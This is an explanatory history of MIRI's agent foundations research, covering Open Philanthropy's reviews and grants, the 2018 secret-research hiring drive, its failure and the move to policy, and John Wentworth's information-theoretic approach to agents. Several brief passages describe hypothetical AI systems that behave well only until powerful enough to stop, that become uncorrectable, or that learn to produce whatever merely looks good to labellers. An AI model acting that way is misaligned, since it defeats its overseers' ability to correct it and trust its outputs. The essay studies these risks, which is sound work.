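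They also disagreed about whom to recruit. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to concentrate on academics who worked on AI, because he thought the problem was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained. He said alignment needed to become "a field like string theory", with many brilliant people working independently. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't picture everyone knowing how to build a safe AI without somebody having built an unsafe one years earlier.

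Karnofsky also thought it was odd to attack these questions with pure theory when researchers would later have AI systems to experiment on. Yudkowsky compared doing without the theory to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work given infinite computing power. Soares later made the same argument using Shannon and chess, but nobody in this transcript mentions Shannon, and Turing appears only in the phrase "Turing machine". Yudkowsky's historical example was Leo Szilard, who struggled to get other people to take the nuclear chain reaction seriously.

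### Five results, twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated five results that MIRI had chosen from its previous 18 months of research. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to lean towards work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. All five results belonged to what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the core of agent foundations. One, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, showed that a certain kind of theorem-proving program can safely reason about programs like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, which the workshops had also covered.

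Two of these four, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", each concerned a different ability that a good reasoner should have. The reasoner should respect proofs, so that if A implies B, it comes to think B at least as likely as A. It should also respect patterns, so that if about a tenth of the known digits of pi are sevens, it gives a distant digit about a 10% chance of being a seven. Soares said the obvious method for getting either ability rules out the other. The other two were an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

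Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers for these papers, though Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified to judge Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. Staff and advisers then met for a full day.

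The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception, and opinions on Kosoy's draft varied widely. Overall, the advisers thought the work equalled what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that such a student would do substantially more with supervision.

One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" found the general problem very interesting but asked why the paper's conditions were the right ones. That is a fair question to ask of a founding theory. Shannon justified his definitions by their implications, and the reviewer couldn't see what followed from MIRI's. The reviewer also objected that the paper ignored how long the calculations would take, although limited computing time is what creates the problem.

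The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought it would help but expected progress to be difficult. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that other research looked more useful, and it called the second judgement particularly tentative.

### Why it gave $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It instead recommended $500,000 for one year, when MIRI was spending about $2 million annually.

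The reason most relevant to recruiting is that Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to increase the number of thoughtful technical people working on AI safety. It also expected that most of them would not come from places such as the top AI companies, where it guessed they might do more good. A funder can accept this argument without believing in the theory. But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem and afraid of being associated with it. MIRI may therefore have attracted some researchers and repelled others, and Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how many of either.

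Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. It valued MIRI's unusual pessimism as a source of different ideas, and credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. It hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda would turn out better. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

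### Was the review fair?

MIRI told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. But it said that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had led directly to logical induction, a more important result, and that it was therefore more confident in those papers than the reviewers were. Soares had predicted the reaction, giving an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call "Asymptotic Convergence" good and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence".

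Soares later said that the proofs were easy, with one taking less than a week, and that the hard part was noticing that a reasoner needs both abilities and that the simple methods conflict. He also blamed himself for failing to persuade Dewey. Dewey had asked which specific failure would occur if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer instead of explaining that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. One critic thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track, or was not doing very good research, than that Dewey needed more than 100 hours to understand its work.

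Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, sided partly with MIRI and donated to it at the end of 2016. He thought the comparison to a graduate student was unfair, because putting a vague problem into mathematical form can be the real achievement even if the theorems that follow are easy. People also make faster progress in an established field than when laying the groundwork for a new one. Based on the mathematics doctoral students he knew at Oxford, he found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented, a higher standard than the wording implied. When Steinhardt showed him passages in which reviewers had questioned the definitions, he accepted that they had considered more than the difficulty of the proofs.

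Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI mainly because it had potential recruits and had just missed its fundraising target, while research on the safety of existing AI methods was growing quickly and needed people more than money. He guessed that this difference alone favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money rather than labour. He found no research agenda convincing, including MIRI's, so he wanted several to survive.

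Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, defended MIRI by citing Thomas Kuhn's history of science rather than the examples of Shannon or Turing. In Kuhn's account, no work in a young science wins general acceptance for a time, because researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as progress. Salamon thought that AI safety was at that stage, so mixed reviews were to be expected. A field at that stage does get mixed reviews, but so does a field that will never succeed, and Salamon acknowledged that much of the work at each stage turns out to be a mirage.

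The review may have cost MIRI money too. With four days left in its only fundraiser of 2016, MIRI had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its two fundraisers in 2015. Soares wondered whether donors thought that Open Philanthropy would now support MIRI, or that it wanted them to give less. The critic suspected that the review had put donors off, but nobody established the cause.

### Dewey's 10%

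Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He defined it as research that aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, ideally with an explanation of why no other description is as good. After many conversations with MIRI, he put the best argument for it roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct a system once it is capable enough.
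2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how a system should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes can lead to catastrophe.
4. Researchers should therefore start by finding such a description.

He accepted the first step and agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system if they can't explain what it is doing well enough to be confident in it. He doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would provide that explanation, and whether it was the only kind of research that could.

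Dewey gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered that much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. He lowered his estimate to about 20% because few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work.

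Dewey lowered his estimate further because he was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason as people do or in ways that people approve of. He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system doesn't need a perfect model of human values. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want it to kill them, and a system that also asks when it is unsure can correct its smaller errors. Dewey conceded that a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop, but he saw a good chance that failures in earlier systems would reveal some of the important gaps in understanding. Overall, he put the chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help at around 10%.

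That 10% assumes that the theory "reached a high level of maturity". A funder would need to multiply it by the chance of reaching that level, for which Dewey gave no number. If that chance were one in five, for example, the result would be 2%. Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the work, because few others would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow, partly because he thought it was a poor way to attract AI researchers.

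When Dewey set out the case for MIRI, he described its work as basic science, which he said had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted. He listed Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, but not Shannon, and he didn't ask how many similar efforts had failed. He also looked for a theory of this kind that had helped with a real AI system. This is a stricter test than Turing's example because it concerns the same subject and the same sort of theory as MIRI's work. The sample is small, as he recognised, since perhaps few people had seriously tried.

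Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He named Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory and pointed to *MIRI's Approach*. He also softened the third step, saying that some early design choices that look minor are very hard to undo, not that any small bug would cause a catastrophe. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miss the marker can read or write past the end, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later. This example supports careful early thought, though engineers could have avoided the problem without a new mathematical theory.

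### One favourable review and a larger grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

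Logical induction works like a market in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, so its price serves as a probability. MIRI's criterion is that no trader who uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Suppose the market kept pricing shares in "this digit of pi is a seven" at 30 cents, always for digits too distant to calculate in time. As far as anyone can tell, one digit in ten is a seven, so a trader could sell these shares for an average profit of 20 cents each. To meet the criterion, the market has to lower the price to about 10 cents.

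The criterion also keeps prices consistent with proofs. If A implies B but B is cheaper, a trader can sell A, buy B and keep the difference without risk. This one criterion gives both of the abilities that MIRI had been unable to combine in its earlier papers. MIRI also found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use, so logical induction is another solution in principle.

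The new review addressed one of Dewey's doubts, the lack of strong advocates among AI researchers, but didn't by itself show that the theory would apply to real systems. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the area.

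When another critic asked what criteria Open Philanthropy had used for this grant, it answered that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She argued that a grant this large should depend on a panel rather than one anonymous expert. Her objection is reasonable, since outsiders can read most of the negative reviews from 2016 but not the positive one that helped reverse their effect. But Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't normally make a comparable grant because of a single review, and that this review mattered because of MIRI's other strengths.

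Open Philanthropy explained its later grants even less. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes the pros and cons as similar to before and bases the amount on a committee's combined judgements. The money was for research and for recruiting through the summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. MIRI first announced this grant as $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added to it in November 2019. Open Philanthropy gave the same brief explanation for the 2020 grant.

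| Awarded | General support | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff chose from a range of $0 to $1.5 million a year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee |

These grants add up to about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) expected the last grant, together with the rest of the 2019 grant, to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures supplied most of that last grant, $6,243,750, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), and other funders supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a programme that, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, offered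 stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety.

The 2020 grant seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last for MIRI's general support. No public explanation has appeared for why this support ended, and MIRI had less need of the money. MIRI (2024) attributed its lack of fundraisers since 2019 to major support in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research plans. Its 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) credits around 350 donors and matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

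Open Philanthropy said it made these grants because they had a small chance of a large benefit, would increase the number of researchers, and would help preserve a point of view it valued. None of its stated reasons relied on comparisons to Shannon or Turing.

### Deep learning within 20 years

In 2016 the advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Views on deep learning had differed at the 2013 meeting, where Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost" and Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around.

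Ten of the 20 years have passed, and deep learning has no serious rival. The leading general-purpose systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained on human writing, human feedback and tasks that a computer can check. They write software, work for hours with little supervision and help to prove new theorems. People still disagree about whether such systems will transform society by 2036, but that looks far more likely than it did in 2016. No leading developer is known to have used logical induction to build or check one of them. The evidence so far supports the advisers' doubt about the theory's usefulness.

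Dewey's preferred alternative has had mixed results. Developers learned to train systems on human examples and approval, much as he expected, and this made the systems far more helpful. He also hoped it would give people confidence that a system reasons in ways they endorse, but developers can't yet show this for their most capable models. MIRI's warning about building systems that nobody understands is therefore still relevant, even though its theory hasn't provided that understanding.

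Ten years isn't long for a founding theory, since practical codes near Shannon's limit took 45 years to develop. But the advisers were judging whether the theory would be ready in time for a particular kind of AI, and only ten years of the period they had in mind remain.

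## MIRI's 2018 recruitment drive and its end

The October 2017 grant came while MIRI was changing the kind of research it did. In its newsletter that December, MIRI (2017) announced that it would double its research team, aiming to add about ten researchers by the end of 2019. It had already hired the first members of a new engineering team, including Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics.

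In a long November 2018 post, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI explained to potential recruits what they would be working on (MIRI, 2018). Several people wrote parts of it, but Soares signed it and endorsed the whole.

### Deconfusion

Soares wrote that MIRI's aim was deconfusion, or learning to think about a topic without talking nonsense. His first example was infinity. At ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed in the nineteenth century, and the question no longer puzzled him, although he was a much weaker mathematician than Cantor.

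Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members pair off exactly. If you add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so the eight extra objects haven't changed the size. The childhood argument fails at subtraction. Removing every whole number leaves nothing, removing only those above eight leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. Infinity minus infinity has no single answer, so you can't subtract infinity from both sides. A student can learn this in an afternoon, although it took a great mathematician to work it out.

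Soares's second example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of its effects by following an intuition he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares told it, expressed all this in three lines. In fact, Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside and others reduced them to the familiar four in the 1880s.

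Soares thought that researchers were still muddled about words like "optimization" and "aiming". Deep Blue would not try to take over the world even with an absurd amount of computing power, and one reason seems to be that it reasons only about a chessboard. A dangerous system would presumably reason about the real world. Reasoning about the real world can't require an accurate theory of physics, because hunter-gatherers who thought the forest was full of spirits still reasoned well about their surroundings. Soares couldn't say why their picture counts as a model of the world when a chessboard doesn't. He also thought that developers could build very capable AI without ever finding out. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and humans now use birth control, which defeats the "goal" of spreading genes that shaped them.

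Yudkowsky had made a similar case that October in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue set in a world that wants to reach the Moon but hasn't discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. One character studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth. The other objects that real rockets aren't cannonballs, and she replies that nobody can aim a rocket at the Moon without understanding the simple case first. This is MIRI's earlier argument about solutions in principle, using Newton as the example instead of Shannon. It has the same weakness, because the reader already knows that simple laws of motion exist, while nobody knows whether intelligence has simple laws too.

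### New heroes and a smaller claim

The examples in the 2018 post include Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus long before it existed as a subject, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who made calculus rigorous well over a century after Newton and Leibniz invented it. They replace the founders Soares had held up as examples in 2015. Turing's name appears in the word "Turing-complete", in a list of muddled reasons not to worry about AI.

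Turing defined computation before anyone had built an electronic computer, but Cauchy and Maxwell each worked on a subject that already had plenty of successful practice. Engineers had motors, generators and telegraphs before they had Maxwell's equations. These two examples show that a precise theory can spread quickly and help a field grow, which is what Soares wanted from them, but they don't show that a theorist can find the theory before the machines exist. In 2018 Soares also thought that the active practical field of AI made it easier to look for a theory than before, whereas in 2014 he had doubted that experiments on existing systems would be relevant.

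He also lowered the expected reward, writing that most people at MIRI weren't expecting solutions to alignment "to compress nearly so well as calculus or Maxwell's equations". This qualification matters because the compression is what makes the Maxwell story so attractive. It appears in a parenthesis within a discussion of secrecy, where a hurried reader could miss it.

### Engineers instead of unusual mathematicians

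Soares wrote that until then MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help. They needed to be about as good as a top Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate, experience in machine learning or any previous research. MIRI was now telling recruits that progress would grow with the number of good people it hired, whereas the comparison with Turing had suggested that a few exceptional theorists could be enough.

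The engineers would help look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small corrections to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The trained network works, but its developers can't easily tell how. MIRI wanted an equally general method for producing systems that people could understand and direct. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to build software for testing its ideas about alignment. Soares admitted that none of this work would soon produce a program that could sort pictures of cats.

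MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language popular with people who like abstract mathematics. A Haskell function has a type, which specifies what it accepts and what it returns, and the compiler rejects a program whose types don't match. Type theory, the logic behind this, can express much more. In some languages, a programmer can declare that a function joins a list of *m* items to a list of *n* items and returns a list of exactly *m* + *n*. The code won't compile if it drops an item, so a program that compiles is also a proof that this mistake can't happen. Soares offered recruits research with feedback as clear as "did my code type-check?", which must have appealed to programmers who found most writing on AI risk vague.

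In the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Charlie Steiner questioned whether a new method would be any easier to understand. He argued that anything that can recognise cats is going to be complicated, whatever its designers build it from, though he thought they might be able to divide the complexity into pieces small enough for people to follow. His objection is a serious problem for a project whose purpose was transparency, and MIRI kept its answer, if it had one, private.

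Soares presented all this as an unusual opportunity. He believed that MIRI was, and would remain for at least several years, at the centre of "one of those rare scientifically exciting points in history". He gave four reasons:

- MIRI had succeeded at deconfusion before, for example with logical induction.
- Its staff shared a taste for getting foundations right.
- Their newer ideas were becoming more concrete and were starting to connect.
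- The wider field of AI was full of energy.

A recruit could assess the first by reading MIRI's papers. The third mattered most for the new research, and nobody outside MIRI could assess it.

### Research that recruits couldn't read

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 2 and 3 comes out as between 1.41 and 1.74. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory, however, helped people invent machine learning. Soares had used probability in 2015 as an example of why foundations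 are valuable, but here he treated the same history as a reason for caution.

Soares also favored privacy because researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private. He thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped hardly anyone, and argued that most scientists could skip Faraday's journal and wait for Maxwell's work.

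The history of Faraday and Maxwell is evidence against keeping research private. Faraday published his research in a long series of papers, and Maxwell built his theory from them. Faraday knew little mathematics and could not have written Maxwell's equations himself, so if he had kept his notes private until he could condense them, the theory would have had to come from someone else. A closed group can still succeed if one of its members can do what Maxwell did, but then its choice of recruits matters much more, and secrecy makes good recruits harder to find.

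Soares acknowledged this, and the first cost he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. He expected the overall costs to be substantial. He also wrote that the evidence of deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Someone deciding whether to leave a good job would therefore have to trust MIRI's account of arguments they couldn't examine.

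Several LessWrong commenters raised the effects of MIRI's secrecy on people outside it. Donald Hobson pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to prepare by reading its current work. A student planning a dissertation on related problems thought it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though he could see why it had chosen secrecy. A site moderator classed part of the post as a "hiring pitch", which would normally have kept the post off the front page, but he thought its theory was worth discussing there.

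MIRI's public work gave outsiders only limited evidence by which to judge its research. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) compares his predictions with his later ratings. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
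| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can trust its successors or helpers | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop parts of an agent working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI said that more of the work had been private than Garrabrant expected and that the ratings didn't reflect its overall progress. Both claims may well be true. MIRI also decided not to publish predictions for 2019, because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of their few ways to follow the research.

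### Workshops for computer scientists

MIRI found most of its recruits through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The workshops lasted four or five days and took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers drew participants largely from communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, and paid all their costs, including travel from anywhere in the world. Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's main recruiter, admitted only people he thought were probably strong enough technically for MIRI to hire.

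MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. By its May 2019 review, one participant had joined full time, four had taken internships and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Recent workshops had around 15 participants. If the 2018 ones were similar, about 120 people attended and fewer than 1% had become full-time staff. That was an expensive way to hire, but MIRI also wanted to help other safety groups, and several participants joined them. MIRI ran eight more in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.

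A rejected candidate's account shows how little even a visitor could learn about MIRI's work. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes himself as a former postdoctoral researcher, mostly in logic and automata theory. He had read some of MIRI's papers and found them interesting, but couldn't imagine how to start implementing any of them. He passed an online quiz, had two long interviews and completed a well-paid two-day programming task, but still had no idea what he would do if MIRI hired him. He found most of the workshop talks so general that he couldn't say anything concrete about them. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

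Shlegeris replied that Arthur was very smart and a good programmer, that he had worried from the start about Arthur's lack of background in AI safety, and that the invitation was a gamble. He also disputed several details. But the central complaint is believable, since MIRI had said publicly that it wouldn't discuss the research openly. A theorist with the right training had reached the final stage and still couldn't judge whether the work was any good.

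The table lists the recruits whom MIRI named in its announcements from 2017 to 2019.

| Recruit | Background |
|---|---|
| Jesse Liptrap | Doctorate in mathematics |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | Computer engineering, software for a genomics laboratory |
| James Payor | Mathematics and computer science at MIT, then a software startup |
| Edward Kmett | Prominent Haskell developer |
| Evan Hubinger | Designer of a functional programming language, former OpenAI intern |
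| Jeremy Schlatter | Software engineer at Google and OpenAI |
| Rafe Kennedy | Physics and philosophy at Oxford, then a data science startup |
| Seraphina Nix | Mathematics degree, research in physics and machine learning |

MIRI (2018) reported that summer that Weinstein-Raun came through one of the workshops. Payor had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Nearly everyone on the list fits the new description of an able engineer or recent graduate. The announcements don't mention anyone who left a university post in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

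Kmett, the best-known recruit, didn't fit easily into private research. In a reply to Arthur, he explained that some of what he wanted to do needed much more outside feedback than private work allowed. MIRI gave him a lot of freedom, so he worked on the periphery of its projects, helping where his experience was useful. He said he had enjoyed it and thought the arrangement had been good for both sides.

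Mathematicians could still apply to the summer fellows programme. MIRI described the 2018 course as more mathematical, and it received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017. The older problems, which anyone could read about, evidently still attracted people.

Measured by headcount, the drive nearly succeeded. MIRI (2019) reported in its fundraiser that it had added eight research staff in two years, and that a ninth, about to start, would bring the team to 20. Shlegeris had predicted that MIRI would hire about ten engineers in the year after the 2018 post, but it hired about five. He had come to think that small differences in ability made large differences to the work, and that MIRI had to be pickier. This undercuts the claim that many good engineers could contribute, because suitable people again turned out to be scarce.

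The growth was also expensive. MIRI (2018) forecast spending of $4.8 million for 2019, up from $2.1 million in 2017. MIRI actually spent around $6 million in 2019 and more than $7.4 million in 2020, when it had the extra cost of relocating staff during the pandemic.

### "Largely failed"

In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI opened its appeal to recruits with another historical comparison, asking readers to imagine living in a world without calculus and what they and some friends could do to notice that something was missing. But Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected. He felt less confused each week, citing the discovery that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into such groundwork, but he expected more exciting results reasonably soon.

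In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Nate Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because progress was slow. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that they do better to drop a project that moves too slowly and try something else.

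Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others looked for new projects or tried to rescue the old one, and many, including Soares, still had some hope in its theory. MIRI named two pieces of mathematics of the older kind as its most interesting public research of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe different ways of dividing a situation into an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

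The pandemic had already stopped the workshops, the last few of which ran in late 2019 and early 2020. Anna Salamon later said the main reason they had not resumed was that MIRI had ended the research programmes it was recruiting for. The person who asked *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* had heard that Shlegeris left in 2020 but reapplied for a job, and got an automated reply from Shlegeris linking to the same quiz as before. A board member answered that MIRI was hiring less since the pandemic but still had some niche positions.

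### Yudkowsky on hiring geniuses

Some people on LessWrong thought MIRI had aimed too low and proposed offering Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as much as $10 million to work on alignment. Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022) that nobody could get great alignment research by paying $5 million each to acknowledged geniuses from other fields.

Yudkowsky reasoned that such people earned their reputations in fields where others can quickly tell good results from bad, and that they might do much worse without that feedback. They had also chosen fields where their talent would be easy to see, which may not be where it was most needed. He thought they wouldn't know where the real difficulties in alignment lie, and that neither they nor their funders could tell whether the work was good unless he checked it, which he didn't have the stamina to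 do. He conceded that very talented people in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading had a better chance than a random person. He had slightly more hope in promising large rewards, to be given after somebody had done good work.

The point about feedback weakens the founding-theory comparison. Hilbert had posed the Entscheidungsproblem before Turing solved it, and logicians could check the proof. Engineers using Shannon's theory could measure a code's error rate. If alignment has no similarly clear problems or ways to check results, success in mathematics is weaker evidence that someone will succeed in alignment. But Yudkowsky's argument also makes his own judgement the standard, and the failure of MIRI's private project is a reason to doubt that his judgement was reliable enough. The proposal to recruit someone like Tao may be a bad one, but MIRI didn't test it in 2018,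 when it hired engineers and recent graduates.

### From research to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more pessimistic about technical work and had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term and that its experience with agent foundations could support regulation.

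The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year, and some of its members continued the work elsewhere. The older mathematical programme thus lasted only slightly longer at MIRI than the engineering project meant to speed it up. *Research*, MIRI's current description of its work, describes alignment research as "a fairly small part" of what the organization does.

### Which promises were hedged

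Soares made clear to recruits that a breakthrough was uncertain. He called the research "blue sky", wrote that it would have central relevance to alignment "if it pans out", and said only that some of his colleagues hoped it might open a way to all the basic problems. He also warned that working at MIRI was a terrible deal for anyone who just wanted a job.

Soares was much less careful about whether the project would last. "None of us expect this research to die soon", he wrote, but two years later its leaders had stopped treating it as their main work. He began his claim that MIRI would be at the centre of a rare scientific moment for at least several years with "I believe", but he gave no odds and didn't say what would show he was wrong. These promises mattered most to someone about to move to Berkeley, and private research made them the hardest to check. The same was true of the claim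 that engineers' work would turn efficiently into progress. Soares stated it as MIRI's belief, but he described it as already true of the research rather than as a hope.

MIRI describes the project as a long shot that it dropped when progress was too slow, which fits the record. Dropping it after about three years was better than defending it for ten, and Soares announced the failure plainly when he could have let the project end without comment. But he couldn't say whether the theory or the execution was at fault, and a mathematician who wants to try something similar can't find out because MIRI hasn't released the technical details.

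## Mentors who seek an information theory of agents

MIRI kept its research private, which left newcomers little to read. Meanwhile, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was publishing his own attempt at a theory of agents on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists. His *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) addressed people new to alignment who couldn't see why anyone in the field would ask what optimisation is, or how an agent models a world bigger than itself. Wentworth used Shannon's 1948 theory of communication to show what a good definition can do, whereas MIRI had used Shannon's chess article to argue that an ideal solution should come first.

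### Why proxies fail

Wentworth starts from a plan that he calls obvious and stupid. People label actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to produce the good ones. People will sometimes label something good when it only looks good, and the system will learn to produce whatever looks good. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not in other situations. Like Soares, Wentworth gives birth control as an example.

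Neither problem is necessarily serious while the system pursues its goal only mildly. The trouble comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Wentworth tells of a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number produced, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded weight instead.

Wentworth thinks some measures hold up under any amount of pressure, though many people conclude that none can. His example is mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. Suppose engineers are designing a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal. If they require zero correlation between the radio signal and the device's internal signals, an adversary might still extract the device's secrets with more complicated statistics, but if they require zero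 mutual information, no analysis of the radio signal will reveal them.

### A leak with zero correlation

The difference appears, for example, when the secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the device leaks Y = X². Correlation measures how closely Y follows X along a straight line. Its numerator is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y. Here XY equals X, and both average zero, so the correlation is zero.

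An eavesdropper still learns a lot from Y. Beforehand, the uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If Y is 0, X must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If Y is 1, which happens two times in three, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.918 bits.

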